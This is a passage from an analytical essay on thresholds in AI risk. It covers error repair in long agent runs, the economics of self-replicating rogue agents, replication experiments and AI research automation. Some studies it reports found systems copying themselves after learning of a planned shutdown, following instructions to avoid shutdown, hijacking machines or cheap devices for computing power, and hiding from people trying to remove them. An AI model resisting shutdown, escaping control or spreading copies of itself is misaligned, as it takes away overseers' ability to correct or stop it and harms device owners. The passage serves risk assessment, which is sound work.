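Doubling the repair rate from 4% to 8% makes runs about 2,000 times longer, whereas halving the error rate in the model without repair only doubles their length. The change would be sharper if the agent could tolerate more errors. If it failed at 200 errors instead of 20, runs would last fewer than 300 steps longer at a repair rate of 4%, but more than a trillion times longer at 6%.

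Checking can also create a critical point. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a puzzle of over a million steps without a mistake by having language models vote on each step. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first to lead by 50 votes wins. The right answer wins 99.996% of the time if each vote is right 55% of the time, but almost never if each vote is right 45% of the time. A small gain in each vote's accuracy, from just below half to just above it, therefore turns near-certain failure into near-certain success.

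This requires the votes to be independent, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. It also helps that the puzzle, unlike a plan to deceive a company's security staff, breaks down into tiny steps that each have a definite right answer.

### How well do agents repair their errors?

The evidence so far suggests that many agents are poor at catching and fixing their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on multi-turn tasks that involved using tools. The model made mistakes in most runs, later fixed about 19% of its faulty steps, and fixed all its mistakes in only 14% of the runs that had any. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that agents also rarely caught their own errors across 2,518 runs in another dataset. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that long runs fail mainly because an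 agent doesn't notice its first error, rather than because it makes so many.

Better models may not always be better at correcting their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 27% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 17% of its errors, perhaps because the few questions it got wrong were the hardest. But in agents' actual work, Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed.

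Researchers have also looked for repair indirectly, in how success falls with task length. If agents recover well, those that get through the early part of a task should rarely fail later. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate can change during a task:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here S is the chance of success on a task of length t, and s sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls during the task if κ is smaller. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models. On a task ten times longer than its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate would succeed 0.1% of the time. With a κ of 0.6 it would succeed 6% of the time, and with the human value, 20%. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their κ was no closer to the human value, so these data show no sign of models approaching a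 point where repair takes over.

This analysis persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate. He also warned that METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* uses repeated runs of the same task to rule out the effect of mixing easy and hard tasks. For five leading models on METR's older task suite, the results suggest that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. On the newer suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, including that the runs are independent.

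*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that long tasks become exponentially harder because errors cluster, but clustering alone doesn't have that effect. If 100 errors fall at random across 100 runs, about 37 runs have no errors, but if they all fall in the same ten runs, 90 have none. Clustered errors make long tasks harder only if the first error causes others that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared different curves for 36 combinations of model and task. In 28 of them, success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step. In the other eight, it followed a threshold or cliff shape, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length and then failing. Such a cliff marks the longest task one model can handle, but it doesn't show that a slightly better model could suddenly handle tasks of any length.

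### Mistakes that can't be undone

Repair creates a critical point only if mistakes can go unrepaired for a while without the risk of ending the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also contains a simple model in which an agent makes an error in 3% of steps, and an unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. Without repair, a run lasts 53 steps on average. The average rises to 187 steps if the agent has a 20% chance per step of fixing the error, and to 387 if it has a 50% chance. Each extra percentage point in the chance of repair adds about seven steps, so better repair lengthens runs steadily but never lets the agent run indefinitely.

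An agent working against its overseers would risk making many mistakes that it can't undo. It can rewrite a faulty program, but it can't unsend a message that has alerted a security team. If one step in 10,000 contains an irreversible mistake, the agent will fail at half of its 6,931-step plans, however good it is at fixing other mistakes. Overseers can make more mistakes irreversible by having systems shut an agent down at the first sign of unauthorised activity, if they can recognise the signs.

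## Does danger begin when an agent can pay for its own copies?

An agent that earns more than it costs to run could spend the surplus on a copy of itself, and the copy could do the same. If the average copy pays for more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down, the number of agents grows without human help. The agents themselves are what multiply here, a point that many other proposed thresholds leave unclear.

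In 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, used a dozen tasks to test language models for *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA). ARA means that an agent obtains resources, runs copies of itself and adjusts to obstacles without human help. GPT-4, running inside a simple agent program, could do a few of the tasks, but not reliably. Copying alone doesn't meet METR's definition of ARA, because the agent must also make money and use it to get more computing power.

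### Segerie's point of no return

Charbel-Raphael Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argues that full ARA would be a point of no return. He imagines an agent that rents a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, for $1 an hour. Once the agent can continuously earn $1 an hour, he expects its copies to multiply roughly exponentially. Their number would probably level off, but by then the agent might resemble a virus that people have to live with.

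He distinguishes early agents, which could copy themselves but adapt badly, from agents that can also hide and resist shutdown. People could probably stop the early ones if they caused enough disruption. The later ones would be much harder to remove, because they would only have to survive in one place to spread again. If the model's files were public, anyone could also restart it. Shutting down the internet would do more harm than the agents, since food deliveries depend on the internet.

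After that, Segerie expects natural selection to make the population better at avoiding shutdown, even if nobody intended it, because copies that are good at surviving leave more copies. He gives a 60% chance that full ARA would lead to a gradual and irreversible loss of control. He doesn't expect the first such agents to kill everyone, and worries more about later generations.

This argument combines two claims, that the agents could multiply and that nobody could get rid of them. Both can be true without a catastrophe. Rats multiply, and no large city has managed to get rid of them, but they remain a nuisance. Whether people would lose control to the agents depends on how capable the agents become, and how quickly. Segerie later agreed with a critic that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, but replied that people working on open models would do much of the improving,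 because useful agents are worth a lot of money.

### How many copies each copy pays for

Suppose a copy pays $1.00 an hour for computing power and earns $1.20, which leaves a surplus of $0.20. Starting a new copy costs $25, and the average copy survives for 100 hours. (All these numbers are invented.) A copy then saves $20 in its lifetime, enough for 0.8 of a new copy. In general, the reproduction number is

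r = surplus per hour × hours survived / cost of a new copy

When r is 0.8, the population dies out. If copies survive for 150 hours on average, each saves $30, r is 1.2 and the population grows. The critical point is an average survival of 125 hours, where r is 1. The table assumes that copies pool their savings and that each is equally likely to be shut down at any hour.

| Income per hour | Average survival | r | Copies after 90 days, starting from 1,000 |
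| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.10 | 150 hours | 0.6 | 3 |
| $1.20 | 100 hours | 0.8 | 13 |
| $1.20 | 125 hours | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| $1.20 | 150 hours | 1.2 | 18,000 |
| $1.30 | 75 hours | 0.9 | 56 |
| $1.30 | 100 hours | 1.2 | 75,000 |

Segerie's threshold of $1 an hour is therefore too low. An agent that earns exactly what it costs to run can keep running until somebody shuts it down, but it has no money left to pay for copies.

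When the margin is thin, a small, smooth improvement in how well agents work could abruptly change how many there are, as the threshold view predicts. If copies survive for 100 hours, raising their income from $1.20 to $1.30, or about 8%, moves r from 0.8 to 1.2. After 90 days, there would be 75,000 copies instead of 13.

But the level of ability at which agents reach the critical point depends on the people trying to stop them. Defenders who find copies after 75 hours instead of 100 bring r down from 1.2 to 0.9. They can also make new copies more expensive. Epiphanie Gedeon, who works with Segerie, thinks that requiring providers of computing power to verify their customers' identities would slow an ARA agent's first steps a lot. If such checks raised the cost of a new copy from $25 to $40, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.75 for an agent that earns a surplus of $0.20 an hour and survives for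 150 hours. If defenders become careless, agents could pass the critical point without becoming more capable.

Growth also limits itself, because each copy earns less as more copies look for the same kind of work. Suppose each copy's hourly income falls by one cent for every 1,000 copies. Copies that start with an hourly surplus of 20 cents and survive for 150 hours then stop multiplying at about 3,300, because their surplus has fallen below 17 cents. If they survive for only 126 hours, they stop at about 160.

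So growth begins abruptly at an r of one, but the lasting population just above that point is small and rises smoothly as r increases. In this example, passing the critical point makes a large population of rogue agents possible, but how dangerous they are depends on how far past it they get and what each copy can do. Gedeon can also imagine a population that stagnates and never turns into anything more.

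### Can agents cover their costs?

CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes how Anthropic and Andon Labs, a safety testing firm, had an agent called Claudius run the vending machines in Anthropic's offices. Claudius, which was based on Anthropic's Claude, negotiated prices with employees over a chat app, found suppliers and placed orders. People stocked the fridge, reviewed Claudius's purchases and helped when it got stuck. It still lost quite a bit of money, mainly because employees kept tricking it. One got $200 out of Claudius by claiming that it had already promised a discount. Anthropic and Andon Labs then added a second agent as chief executive, and Claudius had to agree on prices with it.

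A rogue agent would have no staff to help it, and some of its customers would treat it worse than Anthropic's employees did. But the test began with models from 2025, and selling snacks and tungsten cubes is harder than some other businesses for a program that can't handle physical goods.

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, describes many attempts to have agents fund themselves, for example through prediction markets, gig work, new cryptocurrency tokens and job applications. Many fail and some succeed. It's hard to know how many succeed, because some of the products for sale are guides to making money with agents, and the sellers have a reason to exaggerate. According to the essay, agents should compete well at any work they can do, since they can charge much less than a person.

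Low prices may be a problem for rogue agents too, as a commenter under Segerie's post pointed out. If an agent can earn more than its computing costs, a company can run the same agent and keep the profit. Companies would keep doing this until lower prices for AI work or higher prices for computing power eliminated the margin. In the example above, if competition cut the surplus from $0.20 to $0.05, a copy would have to survive 500 hours to replace itself.

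Computing power could also become much more expensive as AI becomes more useful. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is cheap partly because it can't yet do much of what top people can. Patel considers prices 15 times today's level, which would price out low-value uses. Those would probably include the odd jobs a rogue agent might do. Patel expects the high prices to be temporary, since robots would eventually make chips and data centres cheaper to build.

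The competition argument works best for agents that earn money legally and rent computers. Lawful companies won't compete away the profits from scams, though other criminals might. An agent can also avoid rent by stealing computing power. Clark reports on a 2026 academic prototype, by researchers in Toronto and elsewhere, that runs on machines it has taken over. Such an agent hardly needs money to copy itself. Its growth depends on how many machines it can take over before their owners notice, and owners tend to watch their machines more closely when computing power is worth more.

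The commenter didn't find the prospect of competition reassuring. A company might let its agent rent more servers, start more copies and learn from its customers, because each step saves staff time. The agent would then have most of the features of ARA, except that people could still switch it off. They would have little reason to do so while it made money, and no step would be an obvious place to stop.

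### Rogue agents would be poor and hunted

Richard Ngo replied under Segerie's post that he did not find ARA very convincing as a threat model, or account of how the harm would happen. He argued that rogue agents would operate at the margins of society while people constantly tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI laboratories with far less computing power. If they became rich enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police.

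Ngo agrees that superintelligent agents could do all this. For agents of roughly human ability, he worries more about the millions of copies that won't have to hide or pay for anything because people will deliberately put them to work, including on AI research.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mostly agreed but thought rogue agents would matter in one situation. If people slowed down AI development because it had become too dangerous, rogue agents could keep developing it and catch up. He guessed that their presence might make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate a slowdown could also suppress rogue agents. Greenblatt thought cutting off the agents completely might be considerably harder than slowing down the laboratories, which are few and need human employees.

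Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, argued that even a concerted effort might not eliminate rogue agents of about human ability. Many GPUs are privately owned and untracked, and police have rarely wiped out networks of hackers or insurgents completely. But he didn't claim that the agents could get even 5% of the world's GPUs, or that surviving would enable them to take over. Another participant doubted that people would try very hard. He put the chance that humanity would hunt down all such agents at about 60%, since many might behave like ordinary small businesses.

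The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wijk's points are about how long copies would survive, and he may well be right that some always would, while Ngo's are about how much the survivors could do. An agent with an r above one can still fall further behind the laboratories every year. Stealing a laboratory's newest model would change that, but an agent able to do that would be dangerous whether or not it could pay for its own copies.

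Ngo also said that researchers first used ARA as a benchmark because it roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that people later came to treat it as a danger in its own right. According to Ngo, Paul Christiano regrets the extent of this shift. Ngo considers ARA quite a low bar, because buying computing power is much easier than the expert hacking that more plausible threats would require.

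Greenblatt replied that a low bar can be useful for this reason. An agent that can't manage ARA probably can't do much direct damage on its own either. ARA is therefore a sensible decision threshold, even if it isn't a critical point.

### Agents that copy only their text files

Copying a leading model is difficult because its files are enormous and its developer guards them. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that many agents can reproduce without copying the model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, stores what makes each agent distinctive in text files of about 50 kilobytes. The program is free to download, and the model usually runs on the servers of a company that sells access to it. To reproduce, the agent copies the text files to another server and starts the program there. The text files are at most about a millionth the size of a large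 model.

This makes new copies very cheap, but each one depends on a company that can cut it off. If the company learns to recognise one copy's requests, it may be able to stop thousands of copies on the same day. The average survival time could therefore seem high for months and then drop suddenly. Hosting companies and payment services can also intervene, though according to the essay, agents may be able to switch to other models, hosts or currencies.

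According to the essay, such agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. It compares them to computer viruses and predicts scams, spam and wasted computing power. Viruses can be very persistent. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a widespread form of malware, and within a year it was spreading again. The essay predicts that agents that copy their text files will appear earlier than agents that copy whole models, because they need less skill, and that they could give people practice for the more serious problem.

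In the comments on *Personality Self-Replicators*, the essay's author put the chance of serious harm from self-replicating agents in 2026 at below 20%, not counting scams that people start. Openly available models were still bad at long tasks, so the agents would depend on the few companies whose models were good enough. One commenter gave even odds that such replicators would appear by the end of the year. Another, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found that the best models were expensive and that his agent did little without asking permission. He expected this to change in six to nine months, once open models caught up and people could remove their safety training.

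These agents can also evolve easily, since changing one only takes an edit to its text files. Evolution could make it less safe to rely on keeping r below the critical point. Suppose r is 0.8, so each released agent leads to an average of five agents, including itself. Suppose also that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of acquiring a change that raises its own r above one. If people release 100 agents, the chance of at least one such change is about 39%. At an r of 0.95, it is almost 80%, because the chains of copies run longer before they die out. Most random changes to an agent's instructions are probably useless or harmful, so the true odds may be much lower than one in 1,000. But an agent could also try to improve its copies deliberately, which viruses can't do.

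People may also add to the population by releasing agents themselves. The essay mentions an enthusiast who wants to create and release self-replicating agents. If r is 0.8, copies survive for 100 hours, and people release ten new agents a week, about 30 will be running at any time, even though every chain dies out. If r is 0.98, the number rises to about 300. An observer who saw a stable population of rogue agents could wrongly conclude that the agents had passed the critical point.

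### How well do agents copy themselves?

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They gave two openly available models a program for operating a computer and told the models to replicate themselves. Neither model ever refused, and in ten trials each, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B five times.

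In March 2025, the group extended this work to 32 systems, again with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). A trial counted as a success if the system started a separate working copy of itself on another machine it could access. The researchers reset the machines before each trial and gave the systems no instructions on how to proceed. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

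Pan and colleagues also reported cases where a system copied itself without explicit instructions, after learning during an unrelated task that people planned to shut it down. In some other tests, systems coped with missing software or little disk space, and in others they followed an instruction to avoid shutdown.

The paper states that the ability emerges only above a score of 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models' general ability. Ten trials per system are too few to establish such a threshold. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials 35% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would fail them all 60% of the time. A smooth rise in the success rate from 1% to 10% could therefore easily look like the sudden appearance of the ability.

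Critics of the December experiment objected that the task was fairly trivial. It took roughly 30 steps of copying files, starting programs and fixing errors, which language models already did well. The models didn't have to earn money or improve themselves, so they fell short of METR's definition of ARA. The same objection applies to the larger study. The Fudan group did require a complete working copy, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind had mostly tested separate skills related to replication. But the copies ran on machines that the researchers provided, and nobody was trying to remove them.

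RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers more of what a rogue agent would need. They divided replication into obtaining resources, getting a model's files out, starting it on new computers and keeping it running for long periods. They gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 groups, and concluded that the models posed no credible threat of replicating yet, but could do many of the parts and were improving quickly. The models had trouble with customer identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

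Both weaknesses lower the reproduction number, because identity checks make each new copy more expensive and unreliable copies don't last long enough to pay for the next one. The institute (AISI) suggested that a lack of ability, rather than a lack of motivation, may prevent replication in the wild. Its December 2025 trends report showed success on its replication tests rising from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, but the institute still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

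Modest gains on each ability compound, as they do across the steps of a long plan. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of the four RepliBench abilities would complete the whole sequence 13% of the time, while one with a 90% chance at each would complete it 66% of the time. Success at replication also varies widely by model, from 6% to 81% in results reported in May 2026 by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities.

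### Small models on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. These devices are usually badly secured, and their owners already pay for the electricity. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

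Reports of Anthropic's forecast differ. According to The Straits Times, the forecast was that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026) gives a narrower version: small models could by then match what GLM-5.2 did in the simplified tests, and small replicators might follow soon after. This version could come true without any model spreading in the real world. CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication* reports that none of the small models tested had replicated on real devices without restrictions.

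CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, also reports that Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. A copy that needs 15 boxes has to take over another 15 to reproduce, which is much harder than infecting one. A smaller model, with nine billion parameters, could run on eight of the nine types of hardware that Anthropic tried, but smaller models are worse at planning.

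Anthropic expects the first such replicators to spread slowly, probably taking days to double the number of infected devices. If doubling takes four days when nobody removes the agents, the spread would stop if devices stayed infected for less than 5.8 days on average. A company with a security team could easily remove them that quickly, but hardly anyone checks household devices such as ovens for unwanted software. Infections could last months, so the limit may instead be how many vulnerable devices the agents can reach. As Anthropic pointed out, the agents would also have no central off switch, and unlike ordinary malware, they could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

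Sceptics doubt that such small models would get far, because defenders' much stronger models may already have closed the security holes that a model on a TV box looks for. This is plausible for large companies and well-maintained software, but less convincing for cheap devices that never receive updates, or for hospitals and town councils that leave known holes open for years. Any small replicators that survive there could do a lot of ordinary criminal damage, but they will be too weak and scattered to train better models, so they can't easily keep up with the best AI systems.

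### A red line crossed without a catastrophe

Nearly two years after the Fudan group declared that AI had crossed the red line, no catastrophe had followed. The line may never have been a critical point, or copying files may have been too weak a test to show whether AI had crossed the line people were worried about.

Both explanations are right, but they describe different thresholds. The experiment measured whether a model could make a working copy when the machines were free and nobody interfered. It didn't measure how much a copy could earn, what a new one would cost or how long each would survive, so r remains unknown. A model that copied itself perfectly every time could still have an r of zero because it never earned anything. An agent must be able to copy itself to multiply, but its numbers don't necessarily start to grow once it can.

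The lack of any reported outbreak since 2024 is some evidence about r. Anyone could download the models that passed the test. In the earlier example, with an r of 1.2 and 150 hours of survival, the population doubles about every 22 days. If nothing limited its growth, one successful line of copies would pass a million in about 14 months, and people would probably have noticed. So either those models had an r below one in the real world, or growth stopped at a low level, or nobody made a serious attempt to release one.

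The lack of incidents so far is much weaker evidence about newer models, which are better at planning and at earning money, and it can't show that r will stay below one as they improve. But it is a reason not to call every successful copying experiment a "red line", since people who see several red lines crossed without consequence may take less notice of a result that shows agents surviving and covering their own costs.

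## Does danger begin when AI research no longer needs people?

AI systems that do AI research could make agents more capable, because each better system could help build the next, whereas a rogue agent that copies itself only adds to the number of agents. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI did all of this research while computer hardware stayed the same. Progress would then depend only on software, which includes training methods, data and the programs around a model.

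### When each doubling comes faster than the last

Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take six and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing down. If the next two take only three and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then keeps speeding up and, in theory, becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last and slows down if it takes more.

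Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (This isn't the reproduction number of earlier sections, although its critical value is also one.) For quality to double, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as much AI labour does that work, so the time changes by a factor of

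2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that r never changes.

| r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Gain in quality after 3 years | Gain in quality after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 4-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.9 | 12, 13.0, 14.0, 15.1 | 7-fold | 200-fold |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.3, 10.6, 9.9 | 9-fold | 32,000-fold |
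| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 68-fold | no limit |

With an r of 2, quality would become infinite after 41 months. In reality, r must fall towards zero as software approaches the limits of the hardware, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect them just above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

An r of one is a critical point, but passing it makes little difference at first. The results for an r of 0.9 and an r of 1.1 are similar after three years but differ by a factor of about 160 after ten. The gap opens sooner if the first doubling takes less time. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months, and guessed that automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the last column of the table would describe ten months instead of ten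 years.

Progress that slows over time could still be dangerous. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think the best systems were already improving very roughly that fast each year, with hardware gains included, but this improvement would come when AI could already do all the work of an AI laboratory.

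### How high is r?

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this for computer vision, measuring research effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas, its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a certain kind of logic puzzle.

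These figures mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run and don't fully capture new abilities, so Eth and Davidson adjust them upwards to a best guess of about 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. In the table, each doubling takes twice as long as the last at 0.5, while quality goes to infinity in under four years at 2, so the estimate leaves open whether progress would slow down or speed up.

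Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also found estimates of r above and below one for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They stress that the data are poor. For example, counting researchers misses any change in the average researcher's ability. If an influx of talented people has raised that average, true research effort has grown faster than the headcount, and r is lower than estimated.

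### Experiments need computing power

All these estimates come from years when the amount of hardware was growing quickly. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so the extra computers may explain much of the improvement in algorithms. A million automated researchers with no extra computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. If a GPT-3-sized model could be trained on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a lab with a huge supply of AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or work on prompts and agent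 programs, which need little computing power.

These replies assume that methods that work in small models also work in large ones, and vice versa. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that past algorithmic gains have been larger in large models than in small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would help only on a bigger computer, so progress on fixed hardware would eventually stop. Eth and Davidson themselves raise the related worry that researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, and fixed hardware would provide no new scale.

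No one knows how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of computers. Cunningham and colleagues mention one inconclusive attempt to estimate this from changes in wages and hardware prices. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare what the teams achieve, though this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead would be cheaper.

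Training time is another obstacle, since the main training run for a leading model can take months. But a laboratory could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. If training became 30 times more efficient, the laboratory could finish the run in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

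In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) later estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. They describe both figures as guesses.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used current data to ask whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. Their test holds the number of human researchers fixed but doesn't require it to be zero, so AI could pass while people still do much of the work. Full automation also wouldn't guarantee a pass, because a laboratory without people would still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

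They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation follows a small improvement around the loop:

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient, which raises the index by about 0.065 points.
2. The better model adds to research effort. If each point on the index is worth 15% more effort, 0.065 points are worth about 1%.
3. In the long run, 1% more effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues assume this because both seem to have roughly tripled each year.

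If each additional point makes research 15% more productive, each 1% improvement therefore leads to another 1% improvement, which is the critical point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The best available figure is lower, about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8, released later, scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 9% comes from spreading that fourfold gain over the 16 points, compounded. The staff were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high.

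At 9% per point, each improvement leads directly to about 0.6 times as much further improvement. The loop then can't keep accelerating on its own, but it can still speed up progress a lot. By the earlier formula for chains that die out, a 1% improvement that people make would eventually lead to a total improvement of about 2.4%.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they list another estimate of ten times. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the critical point would be about 7% per point, and a true fourfold gain would already exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the critical point. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in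 six months.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and AI's contribution per point has probably been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that AI will pass the critical point soon. But AI might not stay past that point. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that step free, the total cost would halve but could fall no further, so the acceleration would end.

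### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a first version of an index measuring how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation levels. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3 it collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it finds a problem, works out a solution, and develops, tests and deploys it without human involvement.

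Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at the "leads" level in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at the collaboration level or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic produced these figures itself by examining internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that it risks using AI to judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model that overrates its own contributions would raise the figure without doing any more research. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the quarter of the work that Claude leads was never holding up the rest, Anthropic's models won't arrive any sooner.

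OpenAI's figures for how many research tasks its agents complete unaided have the same limits. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that the public evidence on research automation depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It concludes that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

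Estimates of how much AI speeds up research have varied a lot. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that Claude would have to help its staff roughly ten times as much as it did then for the pace of overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, and guesses that the pace would double once staff worked about five times as fast. If that is right, a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would already have nearly doubled the pace, which is a reason to doubt the fourfold figure.

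In November METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as 1.3 to three times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing. The estimate relies partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

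This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, since an outside group, METR, did the analysis. But Anthropic supplied the data and removed a lot from the published report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

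METR's finding shows that AI progress can speed up greatly before research is fully automated, but a doubled pace doesn't show that AI has passed the critical point. If each improvement led to only half as much further improvement, progress would still settle at twice the pace it would have without AI's help. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but one comparison between two periods is very little to extrapolate from.

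### Does it matter when the last person leaves?

As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the slow step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the part of a process you can't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. If people have to do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast as they would, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

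1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share of the work that people still do | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0% | 10 | 1,000 |

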